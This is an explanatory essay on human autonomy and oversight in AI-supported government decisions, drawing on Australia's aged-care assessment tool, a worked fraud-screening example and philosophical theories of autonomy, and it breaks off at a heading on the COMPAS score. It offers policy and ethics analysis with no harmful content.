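# Human autonomy and human-centric design in AI-supported government decisions

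## How does AI take part in government decisions?

Governments make millions of decisions about individuals each year, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, how much home care an older person receives, and whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Public agencies have used computers in this work since the 1960s, first to store files and print letters, and later to calculate entitlements. They now also use them to estimate risks, summarise meetings and draft documents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, found in its 2023 index of digital government that 70% of countries had used AI to improve internal government processes. Only 33% had used it to improve policy design and implementation, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*.

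An AI-supported decision is an official decision about a person in which an algorithmic system supplies a score, recommendation, summary or draft that a human official may use. A fully automated decision takes effect without a human judging the individual case. Much of the software is simple. The OECD notes that some specialists would not count a program that applies fixed if-then rules as AI, but such programs decide large numbers of cases and raise many of the same questions about who is in control.

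### One decision, from statute to appeal

Australia's Support at Home programme, which funds care for older people in their own homes, is a well-documented case. Parliament passed the Aged Care Act 2024, which sets out older people's rights and the principles under which the government must support those who wish to stay at home. The more detailed Aged Care Rules of 2025 set how the programme assigns funding. Elected politicians have the widest power over the result, because an amendment to the Act or the Rules changes it for every applicant at once. They also decide how much discretion officials will have. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the decision to stop human assessors overriding the software came before the 2024–25 budget. The change took effect on 1 November 2025.

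The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing applies the Rules through a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An assessor interviews the older person at home and enters information about mobility, cognition, daily living and wider circumstances. The tool converts the entries into scores and sorts the person into one of eight funding classes, as Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* explains. The result depends heavily on how people set the points and order the rules. In a submission to the *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care argues that the algorithm gives too much weight to physical function at the outset. A woman with dementia who is physically able to shower may count as independent, although she cannot do it safely without supervision. A different weighting would change the outcome for everyone like her, but neither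 she nor her assessor can change the weighting.

The tool's output goes to an assessment delegate, a second official who must approve it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) requires delegates to read the entire client record before they decide and forbids them to raise or lower an ongoing Support at Home classification. A delegate who thinks the level is wrong may return the assessment once and ask the assessor to review the answers. Officials can therefore correct the facts used in the calculation but cannot override its result, except to switch a client to one of a few other kinds of support, such as an end-of-life pathway.

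This arrangement fits awkwardly into the usual scales of automation. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, uses a scale with five levels:

1. The system offers options and a person chooses.
2. The system acts once a person approves.
3. The system acts unless a person vetoes.
4. The system acts and then informs a person.
5. The system acts with no human part at all.

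The aged-care tool looks like level 2 because a delegate must approve the outcome, but the delegate may not choose a different funding level. Knowing that a human approves a decision tells us little unless we also know what that person may change.

The older person can dispute the result by asking for a review. About 800 people had done so since the new system began, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, and Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that requests rose nearly sixfold. These counts measure dissatisfaction rather than the tool's error rate, which nobody outside the department has established. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against national agencies, did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for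 Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department published information about the classification algorithm only on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to return decisions about support levels to human assessors. The same day the minister, Sam Rae, announced a narrower plan to let assessment organisations refer cases to the head of the department when the tool had not captured a person's needs. In October the Ombudsman recommended that delegates be allowed to substitute their own decision when an outcome is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department defends standardisation as a way to share limited funds consistently and fairly. When the Ombudsman reported, assessors still had no legal authority to replace a result, and the government expected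 a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

### Fixed rules, predictions and generated text

The Australian National Audit Office describes the aged-care tool as a "rules-based algorithm" in *Aged care single assessment system*. People write the rules in such a system, and the same answers always produce the same result. Anyone who has the rules could in principle work through a case on paper. A dispute will concern either the facts entered or the rule applied to them.

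Developers train a predictive model on records of past cases, and the model uses patterns in those records to estimate something unknown about a new case. Judges in the United States consult such estimates when deciding on pretrial release, and child-protection staff use them to help choose which families to investigate, as Green (2022) describes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, cite slightly older research on two European systems. In Denmark, software studied in 2021 estimates a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment and suggests programmes to the caseworker. In the Spanish region of Valencia, a system alerts civil servants to possible irregularities in public purchasing, and they can dismiss the alerts.

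A predictive score describes how people with similar records have fared and is not a finding about the individual whose case the official is handling. The rules usually allow the official to disregard the score, but people tend to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. The agency still controls what the model predicts, which records it learns from and how high a score must be to trigger action.

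Language models, which generate text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, have entered government largely through office work. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity-sector professionals in the United Kingdom between June and August 2025, focusing on services for children with special educational needs and disabilities. Local councils there use Microsoft's Copilot assistant and automatic minute-taking tools to organise meeting notes and generate documents. Interviewees also described staff who secretly pasted sensitive case notes into ChatGPT, against national guidance. The sample is small, and the interviewees were partly reporting on other people's conduct. Lyu and colleagues also cite a Local Government Association figure that 95% of councils are using or exploring generative AI, but this combines councils that have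 a working tool with those only considering one.

It is harder to tell who controls a decision when AI provides a summary than when it provides a score, because no threshold marks the point at which a summary begins to shape the decision. If AI-written minutes of a meeting about a child's schooling leave out the mother's objection, an official who reads only the minutes will decide the case without knowing she objected, and neither of them may ever find out about the omission. AI agents are programs, often built on language models, that carry out a series of actions, such as searching the internet and interpreting the results, without a person directing each step. A government office that let an agent request documents or close a file would be delegating actions as well as writing.

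### A worked example: 100,000 benefit claims

The arithmetic of prediction matters to almost every argument about these systems. In a hypothetical example, an agency screens 100,000 benefit claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its predictive system flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
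| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| All claims | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

The system flags 6,500 people and is right about 1,600 of them, or roughly 25%. Written as a probability, the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent is

(0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.065 ≈ 0.25.

The system is working as designed, but honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among the fraudsters. The system classifies almost 95% of all claims correctly, while one that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly. If 20% of claims were fraudulent, about 80% of the same system's flags would be correct. An agency can therefore learn little from a vendor's accuracy figures unless it knows the rate of fraud in the population it will screen.

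The harm done by the 4,900 mistaken flags depends on how the agency responds to a flag. An honest claimant loses a few minutes if a caseworker phones to ask for a missing payslip, but thousands of people lose income they are entitled to if the agency stops payment until claimants prove their innocence. The agency also chooses the cut-off score for flagging claims. A stricter cut-off would spare some honest claimants but let more fraud through, and computer science cannot determine which balance is right.

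### From caseworkers to system designers

Long before governments used AI, scholars of government had noticed that written policy and actual policy differ. The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account in 1980. He used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as police officers, teachers and welfare workers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. Lipsky argued that their routines and shortcuts effectively become the policy, so policy is actually made in "the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers".

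These officials face two conflicting demands, which Lipsky called an "essential paradox". They should treat everyone equally by following rules fixed in advance, but they should also respond to each person's circumstances, departing from the rules when necessary. Green explains that more of one means less of the other, and that no objective formula sets the balance. Software appeals to agencies partly because it applies rules so uniformly. Agencies expect it to provide consistency and lower costs, and it removes the prejudices of individual officials. However, it cannot respond to circumstances its designers did not foresee.

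Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how officials' discretion changed as two Dutch agencies computerised. Officials who awarded student grants once had enormous leeway. They telephoned students to ask how they were doing, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and each automated step forced the agency to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged an objection.

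Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each weigh the circumstances of a speeding offence. After that, a camera recorded the number plate and a central agency sent out a fixed fine with no human involvement. Drivers who proved that a traffic sign had been missing could no longer hope for a reduction, because the new law did not allow one.

Bovens and Zouridis describe a shift from street-level bureaucracy to screen-level bureaucracy, where officials work through a computer that narrows their choices, and then to system-level bureaucracy, where no official handles routine cases. They argue that discretion moves to the lawyers and software designers, who must decide what vague terms in legislation mean when they turn it into code. Their interpretation then applies to every case, so a mistake affects everyone the rule covers rather than one caseworker's clients. In the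 student grants system, for example, an administrative court later rejected the designers' interpretation of the rules on travel expenses.

This account covers only large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under if-then laws, and its authors left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Goldsmith and Yang argue that newer AI instead redistributes discretion among levels of an institution, taking over routine work and leaving officials better informed for complex cases. However, their paper is mainly conceptual, and the Danish and Valencian examples come from settings where officials had kept the authority to disagree. These examples show that software need not remove discretion, but they do not rule out that it did so in the Dutch agencies, where the law was rewritten to suit automation.

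The Australian case supports the older account, with one amendment. Assessors lost their discretion, but it would be odd to say that the tool's designers gained it, because they did not control how officials were to use the software, which was the decisive choice. Lynda Henderson, who helped to design the tool, felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm, according to Open Forum.

### Whose control?

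When people complain that a computer has taken control of a decision, they may mean control by the person affected, the official or the public, whose interests often differ. The Dutch student whose grant an official reduced because she could sew had no more control than she would have had under a machine, because the official had the discretion. If Australian assessors could again override the computer, they would have more power, but the older people they assess would benefit only if the assessors used it well. Citizens exercise control through elections, legislation and scrutiny of agencies. They can lose it when programmers decide, out of public view, what a vague statute means, even if no claimant is worse off.

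At the benefit agency, a flagged claimant will want to explain herself before her payments stop. The caseworker will want the authority to discard a flag that makes no sense. Voters can reasonably expect to decide whether catching 1,600 fraudulent claims is worth casting suspicion on 4,900 honest people. The agency could grant any one of these without granting the other two.

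## What does human autonomy mean when the state decides?

Every decision a benefits agency makes limits somebody's choices. A claimant who is refused has less money to spend, and so do the taxpayers who fund successful claims. If every such limit violated autonomy, no government could collect taxes or enforce a speed limit without wronging people, and it would hardly matter whether AI had supported the decision. Anyone who objects to AI-supported decisions on grounds of autonomy therefore needs a way to distinguish the constraints that violate it from those that do not.

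Autonomy means self-government. Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to form their own values and guide their life by them, under conditions that make this possible. Philosophers disagree about how much it depends on a person's mind and how much on their circumstances. The disagreement affects how we should assess the hypothetical agency whose predictive system wrongly flagged 4,900 honest claimants. Suppose one of them is a single mother halfway through a bookkeeping course. The agency stops her payments, investigates for six weeks, finds nothing wrong and pays her the money it withheld. By then she has fallen behind on her rent and dropped out of the course.

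### Motives of one's own

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to act on that craving. When he gives in, he can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moves him (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). Frankfurt was writing about free will, which he thought people exercise when they act on the desires they want to act on. Other philosophers used the idea as a model of autonomy.

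Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, likewise held that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them, but he added that they must come to do so in the right way, a condition he called procedural independence. Manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning defeat it, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, but a person who meets it may hold any values. Critics of both philosophers asked what makes the higher desire a person's own. If the answer is a still higher desire, the same question applies to that desire, and so on without end. According to *Disputing Autonomy* (2008), Frankfurt's reply relies on the structure of a person's desires and Dworkin's on the process that produced them.

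On these accounts, the flag itself does little to reduce the claimant's autonomy, because she still wants to be a bookkeeper and still approves of wanting it. She loses autonomy only if the agency's conduct affects her motives, for example if a threatening letter frightens her into withdrawing a valid claim. She might also decide, after a third investigation, that she never wanted to be a bookkeeper. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), give the example of an employee who keeps missing promotion and comes to believe that management jobs are unattractive.

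Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still clearly lack autonomy. The claimant's case suggests the same. She lost control of an important part of her life for six weeks, and it is hard to explain why that matters by looking only at her motives.

For Immanuel Kant, a person is autonomous when she follows moral principles that she gives to herself and could also will as laws for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* calls this moral autonomy, to distinguish it from personal autonomy, which people can show in any part of their lives. No agency can take moral autonomy from the claimant, who can refuse to lie on a form even if lying would restore her payments. But an agency can fail to respect her moral autonomy by taking action that affects her without offering any reason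 she could assess. Rubel, Castro and Pham build on this idea in their Reasonable Endorsement Test, which permits an action only if it is allowed by principles that everyone subject to the action could reasonably endorse.

### Other people and available options

*Relational autonomy* (Mackenzie and Stoljar, 2000) collects essays by feminist philosophers who thought the standard accounts of autonomy paid too little attention to social life. Mackenzie and Stoljar, quoted in Baumann (2008), define relational accounts by a shared conviction that "persons are socially embedded" and that race, class, gender and ethnicity shape their identities. Baumann adds that most theories of autonomy now count as relational in this broad sense, and that the open question is which social conditions matter and how.

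The essays examine how oppression can impair a person's capacity for autonomy by damaging their self-worth, memory and imagination. A claimant whom officials repeatedly treat as a suspect may stop trusting her own account of her circumstances, or stop giving it. Only empirical research can show whether this happens to many claimants.

Marina Oshana goes further and argues that the right social relations are part of autonomy itself. Rubel and colleagues retell her example of the "angel of the house", a wife who has chosen a subservient life and finds it wholly gratifying. She has no say in the family's finances and never learned the skills she would need to leave. Oshana concludes that the wife is not autonomous because she lacks the power to run her own life, even though that life fits her values. This reasoning applies directly to people who live on public money, though some readers will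 find the verdict condescending to a contented woman.

Oshana calls the missing condition substantive independence. People have it when they have basic security, can hold unpopular values without reprisal, are free of misinformation that hampers their choices, and are not controlled through money. A person who depends on the state for support can still meet the last condition, provided the state does not attach inappropriate terms or cut off the support arbitrarily. The claimant does not meet it if the agency can stop her income because of a score she cannot see or answer. Misinformation could also undermine her independence. If a language model drafted the agency's letter and gave the wrong reason for the suspension, she might spend the six weeks collecting payslips to rebut it.

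Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* sets out Joseph Raz's three conditions for being part-author of one's life: the capacity for autonomy, an adequate number of significant options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* recounts Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed or tricked him, but he cannot lead his life on his own terms because he has almost nothing worthwhile to choose between. Having many options does not help if they are all bad. Someone who must constantly think about survival may make many decisions and still have little autonomy.

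For Raz, then, the claimant's loss depends on what the suspension did to her options. For six weeks she chose between rent and food, and the back payment did not restore her place on the course. If a caseworker had cleared the matter up by telephone on the first day, she would have lost almost nothing. Wall argues that whether an obstacle comes from other people or from nature makes less difference to the value of our options than philosophers commonly maintain. If so, a software error would harm her roughly as much as a spiteful official would. This seems right about her rent but less convincing as a full description of what happened to her, and *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that Raz's own treatment of coercion is deeply relational.

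### Living at someone's mercy

Philip Pettit offers the clearest solution to the puzzle about constraint. He writes about freedom, which philosophers usually distinguish from autonomy, but Oshana draws on his work to explain substantive independence. In the Persuasion interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, he describes a Roman slave whose kind and gullible master lets him do almost anything. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he is unfree because he acts only by his master's permission, a condition Pettit calls domination. American colonists had a similar complaint in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the unpopular Stamp Act tax but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished.

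Pettit concludes that a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with her, and that a government can interfere with people without dominating them. It avoids domination when citizens have enough control, through elections, courts, the media and protest, over how it makes and imposes laws. Pettit admits that this is a demanding ideal. His rule of thumb for relations between people is that they should be able to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

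On this view, a tax or a refused claim need not violate anyone's freedom. Even the wrongly flagged claimant may have suffered a mistake but not domination, if a public rule set the grounds for suspending payments, an independent person would hear her case and voters could change the rule. If the agency may instead suspend anyone because of a secret score, the 93,100 honest claimants it did not flag are also unfree because they receive their money only as long as the agency chooses to pay it, and a count of wrongful suspensions would not measure this loss.

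Pettit's solution is weakest in requiring that citizens have "enough" influence. One voter among millions has practically no influence over how a fraud model weights a variable, and such details rarely decide elections. A claimant's protection against domination therefore depends mostly on whether she can challenge the decision in her own case.

### Combining the accounts

Rubel, Castro and Pham hold that autonomy has two parts, rather than choosing between accounts based on people's motives and accounts based on their circumstances. Procedural independence requires a person to reflect on her values, reason fairly well and see herself as able to carry out a plan. Substantive independence, which they take largely from Oshana, requires attractive options, control over meaningful parts of life, self-respect and relative financial independence.

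They defend the combination by arguing that rival theorists mostly agree about which treatment is wrong. On John Christman's procedural account, people are autonomous if they are competent and would not feel alienated from their values after sustained reflection on how they acquired them. He and Oshana both think that a woman raised to be subservient in oppressive circumstances has been wronged. Christman would say she would probably reject her values if she understood their history, while Oshana would say she lacks the power to live otherwise. The two theorists disagree about a successful professional who longs to defer to a controlling partner but does not live that way. Oshana counts this woman as autonomous and Christman does not, but neither can point to anybody who has wronged her. Rubel and colleagues want to judge institutions, so they can leave the dispute open. They treat alienation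 as evidence that something has gone wrong in a person's circumstances, and do not make its absence a strict requirement for autonomy.

The two parts also affect each other. The flagged claimant may be able to plan, but she cannot use that ability if nobody tells her why the money stopped or when it will resume. Losing her income may cause enough stress to impair her judgment.

Rubel and colleagues illustrate substantive independence with New York City's street stops, which relied on officers' judgment. Police stopped people 4.4 million times between 2004 and 2012. They frisked people for weapons in 52% of the stops and found none in 98.5% of the frisks. In 2009 officers failed to name a specific suspected crime in 36% of stops, up from 1% in 2004. About 52% of the people stopped were Black, in a city whose population was 23% Black. A single stop usually took a few minutes, but the practice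 as a whole meant that many residents could go about their lives undisturbed only if the police chose to let them.

An agency that asks only whether each fraud flag is a serious burden could miss the harm caused by repeated flags. Rubel and colleagues distinguish local autonomy, over a particular decision or area of life, from global autonomy, over one's life as a whole. A single flag that is quickly corrected reduces local autonomy at most. But if flags return every year for reasons a family cannot discover, the family may organise its life around avoiding them, which would reduce its global autonomy.

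### When a majority approves

Political autonomy is citizens' shared capacity to make and revise the rules and institutions that govern them. It can conflict with personal autonomy even when a vote is fair. Suppose that 70% of voters, after an honest public debate, approve a fraud-detection system that treats frequent changes of address as a warning sign. Of the 98,000 honest claimants, 2,000 belong to travelling families. The system wrongly flags 1,000 of them and 3,900 of the other 96,000. The error rate among all honest claimants is still 5%, but it is 50% for travelling families and about 4% for everyone else. The agency suspends payments after each flag, so these families can secure their income only by giving up the travelling life they value.

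Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, discuss several tests of whether a government is justified in using its power. Oshana understands political autonomy as a genuine opportunity to participate. The system passes that test because the travelling families campaigned and voted, even though they lost. Under Christman's stricter test, political principles are legitimate only if reasonable citizens subject to them would not be "understandably alienated from them". Pettit asks whether the losers could regard their disappointment as "just tough luck". A random audit of one claimant in 20 would pass easily, but a system that picks out half of the travelling families every year because of how they live would not. A small minority can also expect to lose the next vote, so the chance to participate is too weak a test by itself.

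Predictive policing raises a similar problem. PredPol, launched in 2011, predicted where crime would occur and marked those places on a city map for police to patrol. Rubel and colleagues report some evidence that it was effective against property crime. They also report the criticism that such tools repeat past biases in policing and harm communities of colour. Residents across a city may welcome fewer burglaries, while those in a few neighbourhoods have to live with the extra patrols.

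Protecting a minority also takes away some political autonomy. If judges block the fraud-detection system, a handful of unelected people have overruled the voters. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Pettit for Persuasion, objected that such institutions draw on a narrow and mostly affluent elite, which might come to dominate everyone else. Pettit agreed that this was a danger. In the example, voters could keep most of what they wanted by requiring a telephone call before any suspension. If they removed address history from the model instead, they might have to accept more fraud. Political autonomy can also shrink without such a conflict if citizens can no longer follow how the state reaches its decisions. The philosopher John Danaher calls this danger algocracy.

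### Do officials have a claim of their own?

Officials also speak of autonomy, usually meaning the freedom to use their professional judgment. The usual argument for this freedom is that it helps them serve citizens. An aged-care assessor who sees that a woman with dementia is unsafe in the shower should be able to act on it. Independence can also protect the public from politicians. Mounk observed that judges who expect the president to dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling may rule differently. In both examples, the official's freedom is valuable because it benefits other people.

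An official's autonomy at work may have value beyond its effect on the quality of decisions. Rubel and colleagues imagine an employee, Ali, who runs most of her life as she pleases but lacks local autonomy at work, because her employer keeps assigning her to projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for a change. An experienced assessor whose job shrinks to filling in fields on a screen suffers a comparable loss, even if the software decides every case better than she did.

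The Kantian idea of acting on principles one accepts supports a stronger claim. In Australia's Support at Home programme, a delegate must approve, in her own name, funding levels she is not allowed to change, even if she believes they are wrong. She can reasonably ask to record her disagreement or to have the department take responsibility for the result.

Neither argument gives her a right to decide the case. Autonomy is authority over one's own life, while official discretion is authority over someone else's. The Dutch official who reduced a student's grant because the student could sew was exercising professional judgment, but from the student's side it looked much like domination. An official's interest in satisfying work is a good reason to design her job well, but it cannot outweigh a claimant's interest in a correct and answerable decision. Giving officials the power to override software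 therefore has to be justified by the benefit to claimants.

### Is autonomy only a new name for fairness?

A sceptic might say that the idea of autonomy adds nothing to our understanding of these harms. The bookkeeping student suffered from an inaccurate prediction, the travelling families from unfair treatment, and people whose records the agency searches too freely from a loss of privacy. Some writing on the subject invites this objection. For example, *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) describes autonomy as closely tied to privacy, justice and transparency, and lists unrepresentative data among the threats to it in machine learning. If every defect in a system counts as a defect of autonomy, the word no longer helps to identify what is wrong.

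We can test the objection by imagining a system without the familiar faults. Suppose a fully automated system sets each claimant's monthly payment. It always chooses the amount that best matches the person's need, it works equally well for every social group, and it uses only records that claimants have willingly shared. It gives no explanations, and nobody can appeal. One month a claimant's payment falls by a fifth. She has recently moved in with her sister, taken an extra shift and turned 40, and she has no idea which of these caused the cut.

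She has no complaint about accuracy, bias or privacy, but she cannot tell whether a second extra shift would leave her better or worse off, or whether she should move out again. She is less able to guide her life by her own plans because she cannot predict how the state will respond to them. She also resembles the slave with the kind master. She fares well under the system this year, but the agency could change it next year without her knowing, and she would have no means of objecting.

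The sceptic can reply that fairness, properly understood, includes a right to reasons and a hearing. Many lawyers use the word that way, and in that sense the disagreement is partly about terminology. Even so, autonomy helps to explain why she is owed reasons and what sort she needs. She needs to know which facts lowered the payment and what would raise it again, and the program's source code would be no use to her. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues also see the difficulty of contesting a model's results as a sign that developers have not yet accepted autonomy in practice. That difficulty would remain even if the results were accurate.

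The example assumes a perfect system, which no agency has. Without appeals, an agency loses one of its main ways to find errors, so a system that no one can challenge is unlikely to stay accurate. The sceptic is still right about many ordinary cases. The bookkeeping student's most direct complaint is that the agency got the facts wrong, and a better model might have spared her. Rubel and colleagues do not present autonomy as the only value that matters, and there is no need to invoke it when a simpler complaint is enough.

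### Reliable payments as a source of autonomy

Defenders of automation can also argue that it supports autonomy. People without an income of their own depend on a partner, employer or charity willing to support them. Pettit argues that they need education, medical cover and unemployment insurance to be able to look others in the eye, and that only a state can guarantee these. The angel of the house would be in a stronger position if she knew that a sufficient benefit would arrive on the first of the month after she left. An automated system that pays the right amount on time may do more for her autonomy than a sympathetic caseworker with a six-week backlog.

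Automation can also free people from the whims of officials. After a computer began deciding Dutch student grants, a student who could sew her own clothes no longer had to worry about which official handled her file.

Wall, however, describes someone who always gets what she would have chosen but has no say in whether she gets it. Her life suits her, but she has no control over it. The Dutch system left students some control. They could object to a decision, and because the rules were fixed, they could in principle work out their grants before deciding where to live. A claimant whose payments depend on a predictive score would find it much harder to plan this way, even with the full details of the model, because her score can change when the agency retrains the model on other people's records.

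## When does an algorithmic decision fail to respect a person's autonomy?

No agency can give every claimant the decision she wants, but Rubel, Castro and Pham think that respecting her autonomy requires treating her in a way she could accept as justified. An action passes their Reasonable Endorsement Test if it is allowed by principles that everyone subject to the action could reasonably endorse. They develop the test in *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, a chapter of *Algorithms and Autonomy*, by combining ideas from Kant and several modern philosophers.

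### From Kant to reasonable endorsement

Each of us treats our own ability to decide what matters as a source of value. The Kant scholar Christine Korsgaard argues that consistency then requires us to value the same ability in everyone else. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means to our ends. This rule is vague, because a tax office uses taxpayers as a means every day. Derek Parfit interpreted it more precisely, as a ban on treating people in any way they could not rationally consent to.

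Parfit also turned Kant's demand for principles that could be laws for everyone into a version of the Golden Rule: we should treat people only in ways we could rationally accept if we knew that we would have to take every affected person's place. The designer of a fraud-detection system would have to imagine life as an investigator, a taxpayer and an honest claimant whose payments have stopped.

John Rawls distinguished being rational from being reasonable. Rational people have aims and can work out how to pursue them. Reasonable people are also willing to keep to fair terms of cooperation as long as others do. A benefit fraudster has a rational objection to fraud detection but not a reasonable one, because he wants other people to fund a scheme whose terms he breaks.

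T. M. Scanlon's theory comes closest to the finished test. He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject, which requires comparing different people's complaints. A person cannot reasonably reject a rule on the grounds that it burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else at least as much and bring no great benefit.

Rubel and colleagues say that their phrase, "could reasonably endorse", serves a similar purpose to rival formulas. They prefer it because it is closer to Parfit's Golden Rule and gives people two ways to accept a principle. A teacher might endorse a scheme for removing ineffective colleagues because she cares about education, or because she thinks it is a fair condition of the job. People with no personal stake can also judge whether the terms are fair. They expect the rival formulas to give the same results in the cases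 that interest them, so the choice matters little.

The endorsement is hypothetical, so neither a claimant's anger nor her ticking a consent box settles whether she could reasonably endorse the rule. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, since a system that passes may still be wrong for another reason. *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the argument, leaves open whether the imagined endorsers must know all the relevant facts. This matters for secret software because a person might endorse a system until she learned its error rate.

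### Four criteria and Washington's teachers

This formula is too general to be much use to an agency, so Rubel and colleagues name four things that affect whether people could endorse a system: its reliability, whether it judges people on matters for which they are responsible, the stakes, and the relative burden on different groups. They do not claim the list is complete.

Their main example is IMPACT, a system Washington, DC, adopted to identify and remove ineffective teachers. The city fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and 5% in 2011. Much of a teacher's score came from a value-added model, which uses students' annual test results to estimate how much their teacher contributed. Like the predictive models described earlier, it estimates something unknown from records, but it estimates a past contribution rather than a future outcome. The city had a sensible reason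 to want it, because a teacher could not improve her students' test results by being on good terms with the head of her school.

Reliability here means consistent accuracy, which need not be perfect. Teachers can endorse a system that judges how well they teach, but the American Statistical Association warned that value-added models have large standard errors and produce unstable rankings. It also reported studies in which teachers accounted for about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores. The unstable rankings are the stronger objection, because a small effect may still be measurable. If a teacher's rank varies widely by chance, chance may determine whether she falls in the lowest 5%.

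Even a reliable algorithm can fail to respect people's autonomy if it penalizes them for things they are not responsible for. In one thought experiment, a perfectly reliable measure of how much students learn gives two teachers bad scores, one because she set the wrong work and the other because her classroom has no air conditioning. The second teacher could not endorse losing her job over the air conditioning. She might have been able to repair it herself, but it would be unreasonable to expect her to. Teachers also cannot be responsible for the effects of poverty on learning. In Washington's poorest ward, 88% of students came from low-income families, compared with nearly a quarter in the wealthiest.

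About half of Tennessee's teachers taught subjects that the state did not test for its value-added system, so it scored them on their whole school's results. Teresa Wagner taught physical education and Jennifer Braeuner taught art. Observers rated their lessons as excellent, but their schools' results fell sharply in 2013–14. Wagner lost a bonus and Braeuner lost her chance to be considered for tenure because of tests in subjects they did not teach.

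The authors call the stakes perhaps the most important factor. Teachers might accept even an unreliable score if the school shared it privately as feedback, but they could reasonably demand much better evidence if a score might end their careers.

Relative burden concerns how a system distributes its burdens. An unequal burden counts against a system if it is arbitrary, follows an unjustifiable distinction, or adds to a group's existing disadvantage. Rubel and colleagues think it plausible that IMPACT added to the disadvantage of minority teachers, because they tend to work in the city's poorest wards. For this they rely on a published commentary and do not compare firings by race. Firmer evidence comes from Ohio, where journalists analysed scores from a similar model for 2011–12. Two-thirds of low-poverty districts had positive scores, while two-thirds of high-poverty districts had negative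 ones.

Fairness is deliberately left off the list. On this account, a system is fair because everyone could reasonably endorse it, so including fairness among the criteria would be circular.

### Houston's uncorrected scores

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district used EVAAS, a value-added model licensed from the software company SAS. The software compared the progress of each teacher's students with the state average and sorted teachers into five bands. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over three school years, it "exited" between 20% and 25% of them a year, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017).

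SAS kept its algorithm secret even from the district, which never audited the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct them. *Some Cases, Some Ground Clearing* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) quotes the district's explanation that correcting one teacher's score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the entire district, which might change every other teacher's report.

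The second reason counts against the district, because if correcting one teacher's data would change her colleagues' scores, their scores are wrong too. A colleague who benefits from the mistake could hardly ask her to lose her job so that the mistake can stand. The cost of a new analysis is a better reason, but that cost would have to be very high to outweigh the loss of a career.

Rubel and colleagues find that the system fails on reliability and stakes, and also on responsibility, because teachers are not responsible for data-entry errors. This last finding seems to stretch the criterion, since every inaccurate score would then fail on both reliability and responsibility. The responsibility criterion is more useful for detecting scores that are accurate but measure the wrong thing. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas drew a similar distinction between calculating a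 score correctly and measuring good teaching.

The court allowed the teachers to proceed with their claim that they could not meaningfully challenge being fired without access to the algorithm and data. But it rejected their claim that the scores had no rational connection to the goal of employing effective teachers. Rubel and colleagues note that the constitutional standard on that point is very low, so a system can meet it even if no teacher could reasonably endorse that system. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

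### Loomis and the COMPAS score

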